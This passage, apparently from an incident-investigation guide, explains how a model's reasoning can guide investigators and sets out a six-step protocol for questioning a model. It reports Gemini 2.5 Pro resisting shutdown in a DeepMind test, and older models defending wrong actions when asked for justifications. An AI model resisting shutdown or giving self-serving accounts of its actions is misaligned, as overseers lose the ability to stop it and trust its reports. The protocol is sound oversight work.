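A model's written reasoning can suggest an explanation for investigators to test. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down, which looked like self-preservation. Its reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. This confirmed the explanation, but the researchers might not have thought to try the change without reading the model's reasoning.

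A model's explanation of its own behavior is useful as a lead if it names something an investigator can look up, remove or restore. For example, if the explanation is "I followed the saved note about whole folders," an investigator can replay the task without the note to see whether the model acts differently.

### A protocol for questioning a model

1. Preserve the evidence first. Ask the operator and the developer to stop deleting records, and save the model version, the settings, the full input and a working copy of the tools before anyone fixes the fault.
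2. Question the model later, and only in copies of the session. List the possible causes from the records before reading its answers, so that a confident explanation does not narrow the search.
3. Record every prompt, along with the rest of the input, the model version, the time and every answer, including the unhelpful ones.
4. Ask neutrally, and ask for facts before reasons. "Which commands did you run on the Harbour folder, and what did each return?" is a good start. Do not ask the model to defend what it did. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models, asked in a way that invited a justification, defended plainly wrong actions in 16 to 19 of 20 cases each.
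5. Repeat each question in at least 20 fresh copies and report how often each answer appears. As the subtitle of *Thought Branches* (2025) puts it, interpreting a model's reasoning "requires resampling". Put the same questions to a different model that has the same records.
6. Test every claim. Check facts against a record the model could not alter, and check causes with a replay. If neither is possible, report the claim as unconfirmed.
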